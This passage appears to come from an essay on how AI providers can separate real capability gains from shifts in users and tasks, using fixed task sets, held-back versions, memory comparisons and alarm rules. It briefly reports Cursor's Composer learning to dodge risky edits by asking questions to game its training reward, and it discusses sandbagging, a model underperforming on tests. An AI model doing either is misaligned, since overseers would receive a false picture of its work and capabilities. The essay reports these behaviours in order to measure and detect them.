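| Month 1's system | 80% (live data) | 65% (needs a run) |
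| Month 2's system | 84% (needs a run) | 70.5% (live data) |

Live data fill only the two cells in which the system and the tasks come from the same month, so both differ between those cells. The capability change is the difference between the two systems on the same tasks, within one column, and it is 4.0 points on month 1's tasks and 5.5 points on month 2's.

The 84% and 65% came from standardising, which assumes that each label covers equally difficult tasks in both months. Running a system on the actual tasks doesn't require that assumption. Suppose month 2's hard tasks were harder than month 1's, and the old system would succeed on only 34% of them instead of 40%. Running it on month 2's tasks would then give 62%, and the gain would be 8.5 points, 3 more than the standardised estimate.

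A fixed task set, a stored collection of tasks run unchanged on every version, fills the lower left cell. A held-back version, an older version kept running for a random share of current traffic, fills the upper right cell.

### Running every version on stored tasks

To build a fixed task set from real traffic, a provider can proceed as follows.

1. Draw sessions at random from every stratum, with the users' permission, and exclude them from training data and from the system's memory.
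2. Store the opening request, the attached files, the state of any software the agent will touch, and a way to check success.
3. Run both versions on all the tasks, with the same tools, time limit and judge.
4. Compare the results task by task.

Comparing two versions on the same tasks requires much less data than testing them on separate samples. Suppose the old version completes 600 of 1,000 tasks and the new one completes 640, with 70 tasks that only the new version completes and 30 that only the old one does. The gain is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±1.9 points. If each version had run on a separate sample of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be ±4.3 points, and the same gain could be due to chance.

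The random draw matters because engineers tend to save the sessions that failed. If a system has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, about 400 of 1,000 sessions will fail. If the same system attempts those 400 tasks again, about 240 will succeed, so its success rate appears to rise from 0% to 60%. Rerunning the old version, rather than relying on its recorded results, removes this false gain, but a task set made of its failures will still favour any new version that makes different mistakes.

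Fixed task sets also become less representative as users move on to other work, and they can't show gains on tasks that users first brought after the provider drew the sample. If the provider adds a batch of current tasks each period and runs the old version on those too, it can fill in the whole two-by-two table of old and new versions against old and new tasks.

Fixed task sets also saturate, because a system that already completes 98% of the tasks can gain only 2 more points. According to Anthropic, models took two years to go from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, to saturating it. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

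The third danger is leakage, which is worst for a system that trains on the same traffic the tasks came from. A provider can check for it by sealing half of the tasks and running them only occasionally. If success rises by 9 points on the tasks in regular use and by 4 on the sealed ones, most of the 9-point rise probably comes from leakage or tuning to the test.

### Anthropic's speed test and its stored research moments

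Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

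Users' choices can't affect this series. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and puts more weight on the comparison between models than on the figure of 52. The open-ended scale helps because a pass/fail test of whether Claude could match the human's factor of 4 would have shown no further improvement once Claude passed. But the series covers one narrow task with instant feedback, unlike most of the tasks users bring.

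For a second test, Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 where a researcher investigating an open-ended problem took a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. It chose the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

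Anthropic picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better research judgement than the staff. On another 127 moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But the sample is small, and if the two models' results were independent, the margin of error on the 13-point rise would be about ±12 points, though using the same moments for both probably narrows it.

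Asking for a single next step also avoids the main difficulty with replaying conversations, which is that nobody knows what the user would have said next. In a stored chat, the user's second message responds to the old system's first answer. If the old system edited the wrong file and the user wrote "no, the other one", a new system that edits the right file will receive a correction that makes no sense. But a provider that tests only one step doesn't learn whether whole sessions would succeed.

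Another model can play the user instead. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used simulated coding environments to train its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and that simulated users unavoidably introduce error. For example, an overly patient simulated user would make a version that asks many questions look better than it is.

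### Holding back an older version

A held-back version has real users, who can give their own replies. The provider keeps the old version running and randomly assigns, say, 1% of users to it. At the time of assignment, the two groups differ only by chance in their skills, habits and tasks, including in ways the logs don't record.

If the held-back group produces 10,000 sessions a week and about 65% succeed, the margin of error is ±0.9 points, provided the sessions are independent. But sessions by the same person tend to resemble each other. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin grows to about ±1.3 points.

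*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 experts' experience with experiments of this kind. The experts come from 15 online platforms and four universities. The drawbacks listed include engineering complexity, maintenance, and withholding a better product from some users. At least seven platforms still run some experiments for three months or more.

The two groups start out alike but may diverge. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment that deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. Those users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Both reactions could raise a held-back version's success rate, the first through better prompts and the second if the least successful users leave.

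Users also change what they ask for. In the earlier invented example where capability doubled, a held-back group would have stayed at a 58% success rate. The measured gain would therefore be 15 points in the first weeks and zero once the other users had moved to longer tasks.

Hard tasks can even move from one group to the other. Suppose each group has 800 routine tasks and 200 hard ones, with the same success rates as in the two-month example.

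| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own tasks | 80% | 84% |
| Half of the old group's hard tasks go to colleagues with the new version | 84.4% | 80.7% |

The better version now looks worse, even though the experiment was properly randomised. If only 1% of users were kept on the old version, the extra hard tasks would barely affect the new version's success rate, but the absence of those tasks would still raise the old version's rate to 84.4% and hide the whole gain.

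The provider can detect this by comparing the difficulty of opening requests in the two groups. The groups matched at assignment, so any difference beyond chance is a reaction to the version. The provider can then focus on each user's first few sessions, before habits change, or run the old version on a sample of requests from the new version's users.

Developers can also assign versions by session instead of by user. If people can't tell which version they have, they can't adapt to it, and both versions keep getting the same tasks. But users working on a long project would see inconsistent behaviour from day to day. Those who noticed might abandon sessions with the old version and restart until they got the new one, which would add failures to the old version's record.

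Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely reverse over time, and Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of experiments. The size of an effect changes more often. These experiments mostly tested features such as rankings, notifications and advertising, where users can't respond by bringing harder work, so they are only weak evidence that short experiments are reliable for AI systems.

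To measure how much users have learned, the provider can end the experiment by giving both groups the same version for a week. Any gap that remains must come from the users, since the system is now identical. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quicker method that detects user learning even in short experiments. The method has been applied to many experiments at Microsoft, but its estimate is more vulnerable to seasonal effects. If a school term began halfway through and changed the gap between versions, that change could be mistaken for learning.

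### When one version learns from the other's users

Experiments also assume that the version one user gets does not affect another user's results. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that systems that learn from their users easily violate it. Competing versions often train on pooled data from all users, or rely on stored information that other versions helped to produce.

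Jeunen simulated five methods of learning which of 11 items to recommend, over two million rounds. When each method learned only from its own results, Thompson sampling, which keeps trying items whose value is still uncertain, did best. When all of them learned from the pooled results, methods that always choose the item that looks best did very well by comparison, because they could use data from the other methods' exploration. A company relying on the pooled experiment would have launched a method that does worse on its own.

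A held-back AI system that keeps training on everyone's feedback would similarly learn from the new version's users, and the gap between the two versions would shrink. Freezing the old version prevents this. Training it only on its own users' feedback would also prevent this, but with 1% of the data it would learn less than it did before the experiment, which would make the gap too large.

Experimenters can check for interference without knowing how it happens. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes statistical tests that use the gradual increase in a new version's share of traffic. If the groups don't affect each other, the gap between versions should be about the same when 5% of users have the new version as when 50% do, apart from ordinary changes over time.

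### Following the same people

A provider that can no longer run an old version can follow a panel (a fixed group of users) and compare each person's success rate with their own earlier rate. This takes almost no extra effort and excludes new users from the comparison. It also removes stable differences between people, so it correctly shows no change in the earlier example, where less successful users left and nobody learned anything.

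A user panel can't separate improvements in the system from the effect of practice, and dropout can exaggerate that effect. Suppose everyone on the panel starts with a success rate of 60%. Half learn to write better prompts and reach 70%, while the other half don't improve and leave the panel. The remaining users have improved by 10 points, twice the 5-point average for the original panel, even though the system hasn't changed.

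Combining a panel with a held-back version separates the gain from a better system ($\tau$) from the gain from practice ($\lambda$). The panel's change is the sum $\tau + \lambda$ from the tenure section. If a randomly chosen part of the panel keeps the old version, its change is $\lambda$ alone, and subtracting that from the change in the rest of the panel leaves $\tau$. This works as long as people learn at the same speed, and leave at the same rate, with either version.

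### A model that changes every five hours

Cursor trains Composer on how people respond to it in live use and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on fixed tests to make sure nothing has got significantly worse. It also compares versions on live users. In a randomised test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

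A check for regressions will miss small gains that build up across releases. At one release every five hours, a model could go through 144 versions in 30 days. If each version gained 0.03 points, the total would be 4.3 points, but no single comparison would detect a change. A provider watching for new capabilities should therefore compare the current version with a snapshot (a complete stored copy of the system) from the date of its last formal assessment, not just with the previous release.

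Continual training can also improve a measure without improving the work. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the training reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Suppose a model makes 800 safe edits, of which 90% survive, and 200 risky ones, of which 40% do. If it asks a question instead of making 100 of the risky edits, the share of edits that survive rises from 80% to 84.4%. A randomised comparison would still show this rise, because the new version causes it. As a share of all requests, surviving edits would fall from 80% to 76% if none of the questions led to an edit that survived. Cursor noticed the problem because it also monitored how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward.

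### Memory on, off and swapped

A provider can separate the effect of stored memory from that of the user's own experience by holding the request fixed and changing only the memory. The provider has to turn off writing to memory during these runs, or memories saved from earlier test tasks will help with later ones.

| Runs compared on the same request | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Memory on and memory off | What the stored memory adds |
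| The user's own memory and another user's | What depends on knowing this user or project |
| Today's memory and an older copy, with one model | What memory has gained since the older copy |
| Today's model and an older one, with one copy of memory | What further training has changed |

Suppose a provider uses one model to replay requests from new users and from people who signed up six months ago, with these invented results.

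| Requests from | Memory used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New users | None | 60% |
| Six-month users | None | 66% |
| Six-month users | Another user's | 67% |
| Six-month users | Their own | 71% |

In live use, the two groups would be 11 points apart. Six of those points remain with memory off, so they come from the experienced users' prompts and choice of tasks. Memory adds the other five. One of these appears even with someone else's memory, which suggests it comes from general lessons about how to do the work. The other four depend on what the system has stored about the particular user. Swapping memories between users would expose private information, so the provider needs volunteers or people who already share a project.

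This split can overstate the benefit of memory. People who know that the system remembers their preferences stop stating them, so a request for "the usual format" is bound to fail with memory off. A new user's fuller prompt might have succeeded without memory.

### What experiments with memory have found

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same task sequences under three conditions in *EvoLink-Bench*. They wiped the agent's saved files and memory before each task, kept both but switched off memory updates, or kept both and allowed updates. Some tasks test whether the agent can use facts and rules it saw earlier, and others are practical work such as coding and data analysis. The average scores below, out of 100, are for two coding agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra.

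| Agent and kind of task | Wiped | Kept, no updates | Kept, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, facts and rules | 45.3 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenCode, practical work | 57.0 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Codex, practical work | 56.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

Keeping earlier material helped OpenCode a great deal with facts and rules but hardly at all with practical work. Codex gained about 3.5 points from updates, but the gain came from one kind of task, interactive web graphics. Excluding those tasks, it lost 1.7 points.

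The study also contains an accidental placebo test. An agent called DeepSeek Harness had no learning procedure switched on, so the "updates allowed" condition gave it nothing extra, but it still scored 7.7 points higher on practical work in that condition. The runs used different software revisions and weren't repeated, and Chen and colleagues treat the differences between conditions as descriptive only. They say that proving a saved lesson caused an improvement would require matched runs with and without that lesson.

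The gains look modest when runs are repeated. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of memory in web-browsing agents, running everything three times. On WebArena's 812 tasks, the better kind raised success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Across all their benchmarks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. A small accident early in a run changes what the agent stores, which then affects what it does for the rest of the run.

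Task order affected the success rate more than memory did. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard, so the success rate of an agent with no memory starts at about 75% and falls below 40%. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same kind of memory that had raised the success rate by 1.5 points lowered it by 4.5. Some of the stored advice was useless, such as recommending a programming interface to an agent that could only use a browser. Users don't bring their tasks in order of difficulty, so memory that a provider has tested only on a sequence like WebArena's could lower the success rate in deployment despite raising it in the test.

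*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of memory and other self-improvement methods against a baseline with no stored experience, on six benchmarks. The average gain was 1.4 points when the agent worked through each benchmark separately and 0.9 when tasks from all six were mixed together. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about 2.4 points on average, while GPT-5.4 lost about half a point. The same stored experience can therefore make a system more or less capable, depending on the model.

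More memory doesn't reliably make an agent more capable. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that a small initial memory brought most of the gain and that enlarging it added less and less. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps accumulating experience without consolidating it can end up performing worse than it would with no memory. Both results are reasons not to treat a user's tenure as a measure of how much memory is helping. Researchers have studied swapped memories less, since they mostly test memory agents within the benchmark or field the memories came from, as *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) notes.

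The effect was bigger in the largest published test on live users. GitHub (2026) randomised memory in its Copilot coding agent and found that developers merged 90% of pull requests with memory and 83% without it. For its code-review agent, 77% of feedback on comments was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub also ran the review agent on stored pull requests, using only memories from earlier tasks, and reports that memory raised precision by 3% and recall by 4%. These are GitHub's figures for its own product, and a merge isn't quite the same as a success. But Copilot's memories are about the codebase the agent is working on, which could explain why they help more than memories of unrelated benchmark tasks.

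Copilot's memory also shows how the groups in such a test can affect each other. Everyone working on a repository shares its memories, and GitHub doesn't say in its post whether it randomised users or repositories. If it randomised users, developers whose agents had no memory would have worked on code that colleagues' agents with memory had helped to write. That would probably make the measured difference between the groups too small. Randomising whole repositories would avoid the problem but leave far fewer independent units.

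According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes any memory entry that goes unused for 28 days. A developer who returns after two months away may therefore have plenty of experience with Copilot but no stored memory, which helps the provider separate the effect of experience from that of memory.

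## Deciding whether an adjusted change calls for a reassessment

Fully reassessing a deployed system takes far more resources than reviewing its logs, so a provider needs a rule for when a change in the adjusted success rate justifies a reassessment. The rule has to account for chance variation and for the consequences of both reassessing unnecessarily and missing a needed reassessment.

### Noise from users who come back

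Suppose 80% of a month's 10,000 sessions succeed. If the sessions were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10{,}000}$, or 0.4 points. But one person's sessions tend to succeed or fail together. If each user has $m$ sessions, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

With 31 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between a user's sessions, the variance is four times what it would be if sessions were independent, and the standard error doubles to 0.8 points. The difference between two such months then has a 95% margin of about 2.2 points. A provider that assumed independence would use a margin of 1.1 points, and about a third of comparisons would exceed it even when nothing had changed.

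The factor is larger if a few heavy users produce much of the traffic. A provider can allow for this by resampling users instead of sessions. It draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's sessions, recomputes the change, and repeats this about a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. The method works equally well for a standardised rate. If many of the same people appear in both months, the standard error also accounts for how much of their variation cancels when one month's rate is subtracted from the other's.

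In the earlier two-month example, the standardised gain of 4.0 points had a margin of ±0.9. If repeated users make the variance four times larger, the margin becomes ±1.8, which is still smaller than the gain.

A placebo comparison is made between periods when the system didn't change. If the results of these comparisons vary more than the formula predicts, the provider should base its alarm limit on that variation instead of the formula.

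### Watching many strata every week

Suppose a provider checks 20 strata each week and raises an alarm for any whose success rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above its baseline. If nothing has changed, each stratum has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a given week is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%, and the provider would get about 26 false alarms a year.

A control chart reduces this number. The provider plots each week's rate against the baseline and acts only when a point lies more than three standard errors above it. This leaves about 1.4 false alarms a year across the 20 strata, but it is slow to pick up small, lasting gains. A cumulative sum is faster, because it adds up small excesses from week to week. If $z_t$ is the number of standard errors by which week $t$ exceeds the baseline, the sum is

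$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5) ,$$

and the provider raises an alarm when it passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each week pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is happening. A lasting gain of one standard error adds about half a unit a week.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year (20 strata) | Average weeks to detect a lasting gain of 1 standard error | Of 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
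| Above 1.96 standard errors | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| Above 3 standard errors | 1.4 | 44 | 2 |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | 1.1 | 10 | 3 |

These figures assume that the weekly deviations are independent and follow a normal distribution. Real deviations won't quite meet these assumptions, because many of the same people return each week and any error in the baseline affects every comparison. The provider should therefore use a long baseline period, test the rule on past data in which the system didn't change, and raise the limit if there are too many false alarms. The baseline should stay at the last formal assessment, because moving it forward every month would hide a slow gain.

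The provider could also use a sequential test, such as the running product that Li used to detect a changed judge. With 20 strata, the threshold would have to be 200 instead of 10 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below one in ten. The provider can restart the test after each assessment.

Whichever rule it uses, the provider should use sessions from after the alarm to estimate the size of the gain. When a stratum triggers an alarm, chance has probably raised its success rate that week, so its apparent gain tends to be too large.

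### Four signals

Watching fewer series also reduces false alarms. Most providers could manage with four:

- the raw success rate
- the standardised success rate
- the success rate in the hardest strata, as labelled by a frozen rater
- the share of sessions in tasks hardly seen before, for example those that made up less than 0.1% of baseline sessions

The hardest strata need their own series because even a large gain there may barely move the standardised rate. With 500 such sessions a month and the same fourfold variance, the margin for these strata is about 12 points. A 20-point gain would show up in that series, but a 10-point gain might not.

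In the table, "up" means that the series has crossed its alarm limit.

| Raw rate | Standardised rate | Hardest strata | Share of new tasks | Likeliest explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | No gain large enough to detect | Wait for the next scheduled assessment |
| Up or down | Flat | Flat | Flat | An easier or harder task mix | Find out what changed in the mix |
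| Any | Up | Flat | Flat | A gain on routine work, better prompts or a more lenient judge | Check the judge, then run the fixed task set when convenient |
| Any | Flat | Up | Flat | A gain on hard tasks that are too rare to move the average | Run the hard part of the fixed task set now |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | A broad gain, better prompts or a more lenient judge | Check the judge, then run the fixed task set now |
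| Flat or down | Up | Up | Flat | A gain hidden by a harder mix | Check the judge, then run the fixed task set now |
| Any | Flat or up | Flat | Up | New kinds of user, a new feature or a new ability | Run the old and current versions on a sample of the new tasks |
| Any | Flat or up | Up | Up | A gain on hard work that users have begun to exploit | Do both runs and start preparing a full reassessment |

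In the two-month example, the raw rate fell by 9.5 points, but the standardised rate rose by 4.0 points and the rate on hard sessions rose by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the hard-session figure after allowing for repeated users. If new tasks did not increase, this pattern suggests that a harder mix of sessions hid a gain in capability, and the provider should run its fixed task set.

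The provider should run the current version and the snapshot from the last formal assessment on the stored tasks. If the current version does clearly better, the provider has good reason to start a full reassessment. If it doesn't, but success in live use keeps rising, users may have become better at using the system, or the stored tasks may be too easy or too old to show a gain in capability.

A more worrying possibility is that the model does worse in tests than it could. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, lists this as a research category called sandbagging. OpenAI plans to test such models with methods that overcome the problem or to assume a cautiously high level of capability. A flat result on the fixed task set is therefore not enough to dismiss a live signal that has passed the other checks.

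### How low to set the alarm

The choice depends on the cost of missing a gain compared with the cost of a needless assessment. If an assessment costs $C_a$, a missed gain costs $C_m$ and the chance that the gain is real is $p$, an assessment that would reliably find it is worth running when

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_m} .$$

If missing a gain is 50 times worse than running an assessment, a 2% chance of a gain is enough to justify the assessment. This is the main argument for a low alarm limit, and it is strongest when a new capability would change how the provider has to handle the system. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after determining how much cyber capability its Astra model could have. Many Astra and cyber-related research workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. A provider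 that missed such a gain would have continued this work under the old standard.

A low limit can make assessments worse, because they compete for the same testers and hurried ones can miss things. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations ran three days past its three-month interval, and that the delay gave staff time to draw out more of the model's ability. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Frequent false alarms would bring back that time pressure.

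Running a fixed task set after each alarm can avoid most unnecessary full assessments, though it will miss some real gains. Consider a hypothetical provider that gets 20 alarms a year, one of them for a real gain. A run on the fixed task set uses 1 unit of resources and a full assessment uses 50, so fully assessing every alarm would use 1,000 units. If the fixed task set detects 90% of real gains and wrongly flags 5% of false alarms, the provider would need only about two full assessments a year and use about 110 units in total. One real gain in ten would go undetected until the next scheduled assessment.

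The first alarm can be fairly sensitive because it triggers only a test that takes little effort. But if the last assessment found the system close to a dangerous threshold, a 10% chance of missing a gain may be too high, and the provider should go straight to the full assessment.

### Ordinary tasks and dangerous ones

Success on ordinary work may be weak evidence of the capabilities that a formal assessment is meant to find. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical risk is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and the success rate on spreadsheets and bug fixes doesn't measure that.

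Live use also provides little direct evidence of dangerous capabilities. Few users attempt dangerous tasks, and those who do may disguise them. Safeguards block many such requests, so a judge would score them as failures even if the model could have completed them. The link between success on ordinary tasks and dangerous capability is probably closer for cyber attacks, because finding a security flaw and fixing a bug draw on some of the same skills. Even for cyber attacks, a rise in coding success is better used as a reason to run cyber tests than as an estimate of their results.

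A success rate from customers' sessions also can't serve as a warning about a model that customers don't have. OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

AI research is an exception, because a developer's own staff use its models for the work that the threshold concerns. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Success on its staff's hardest tasks is much more relevant to whether that condition is met than success in a consumer chat product.

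### A 50-point rise on Anthropic's hardest tasks

The success rates in Anthropic's June 2026 article are a good test case for the decision table. Staff tasks fall into four tiers: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Success on open-ended problems, the hardest tier, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May.

A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without needing corrections. The chart covers six stages, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (first with internal access only) and Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeated the 76% figure without mentioning the judge or Anthropic's caution about short-term changes in workload.

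Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the change. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions, but even with only 200 open-ended sessions a month and four times the usual variance, the margin of error on the change would be about 17 points.

A change in the mix of work within the tier is harder to exclude. By the limit on the mix effect derived earlier, the share of work that moves, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest success rates, has to be at least 50 points. The gap can't exceed 100 points, so

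$$D \ge \frac{50}{100} = 0.5 .$$

A change in the mix of work alone could therefore explain the 50-point rise only if at least half of the work in the tier had been replaced. Half would be enough only if Claude always failed at the old work and always succeeded at the new, a gap of 100 points in success rate. With a gap of 80 points, at least 63% of the work would have to have been replaced, and with a gap of 60 points, at least 83%. If the gap were below 50 points, the change in mix couldn't explain the full rise even if all the work had been replaced.

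Half of a research company's open-ended problems could well change in six months. But the change is much less likely to have replaced problems the AI could never solve with ones it always solves, so some of the rise almost certainly came from higher success on similar work. Better prompts from staff could still account for part of that improvement.

The measured success rate could also rise because staff check Claude's work less closely. Anthropic reports that staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less for a year. This is a real gain if Claude is making fewer mistakes. But less checking would also lead to fewer corrections, and a judge that looks for corrections may then pass more sessions. The success rule still requires the judge to find clear success, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

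In the decision table, success in the hardest tier is clearly up. Staff are also using Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so the share of new tasks may be up too. Calculating a standardised rate across all four tiers would require each tier's share of sessions, which the article doesn't give. The rise in the hardest tier is enough to justify a run on fixed tasks, and Anthropic already has one in its code-speed test. The large improvement on that test supports a real gain in capability but can't show how many of the 50 points came from that gain.

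Running November's model, Opus 4.5, on a sample of May's open-ended problems would provide the most useful further evidence. Suppose May's model succeeds on 76% of them. If Opus 4.5 succeeds on 26%, the gain on May's problems is the full 50 points. If it succeeds on 46%, the gain is 30 points, and the other 20 came from easier problems, better prompts or something else that changed between the two periods. The same frozen judge should score both models, and people should check a sample of its scores.

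Such a run would be difficult for some tasks. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag that caused the crashes by working through the live jobs and testing one setting at a time. This took Claude about two hours, compared with the two to three days such work would normally take. Repeating the test would require a copy of the broken cluster.

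Data that is easier to collect would also help. Monthly session counts and success rates for every tier would show whether the rates jumped when each model was released, as we would expect if new models were responsible. Sorting the open-ended tier's sessions by kind of work and estimated length, judged from the opening request, would show how much of the tier's earlier work had been replaced by other work. Following the same engineers over the six months would remove the effect of new staff, but not the effect of engineers improving with practice.

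### What current rules and frameworks require

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Live usage data isn't a listed trigger in the rules on timing, but a Risk Report can draw on "other evidence" besides evaluations, which could include success rates tracked over time.

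Anthropic requires a kind of adjustment for one part of its AI research threshold, though it applies to the pace of AI progress rather than to a success rate. A doubling in that pace counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. Better usage evidence could help here, because Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out its earlier AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

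OpenAI measures biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, its tracked categories, at each deployment covered by its Preparedness Framework. In a footnote, OpenAI says past deployment experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need safeguards even though the harm has never happened. The footnote is about risks in general and doesn't mention success rates. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

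Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases reassessment on model versions. After a post-training run, Google checks for a material change in capability, using the model's characteristics and its results on general benchmarks. It does another full assessment if an increase in capability could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A deployment that changes only through stored memory doesn't go through a post-training run, so this check alone wouldn't detect the change.

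Google also considers monitoring after release "as appropriate", with particular attention to incidents. To judge whether a model is near its thresholds for AI research, it may use information about how much its own research has sped up. These passages don't require an adjustment for changes in users or tasks. Google (2026) says it analyses logs after launch to find known and emerging patterns in how people adopt its products. This could help it spot tasks that were previously rare, though Google describes the purpose as improving products and detecting misuse.

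The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives live use a more definite role. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

Providers that sign the chapter run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or user access, among other things. They also monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and analysing input and output logs in ways that protect privacy. Depending on the results, they broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. The decision table follows a similar sequence, with the less demanding test first.

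The Code also requires a provider to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power at run time. Stored memory isn't among the examples, but the provider has to monitor its model as part of any AI system it deploys itself. For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed. The measures on trigger points, monitoring and updates don't mention success rates or require any adjustment for a changing mix of users and tasks.

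The Code also gives the example of a material change in how people use the model. Adjusting the success rate for the task mix removes the effect of such a change. A provider that traces a rise to new users or tasks, and finds no gain in capability, may therefore still have grounds to update its report and carry out the full risk assessment behind it.
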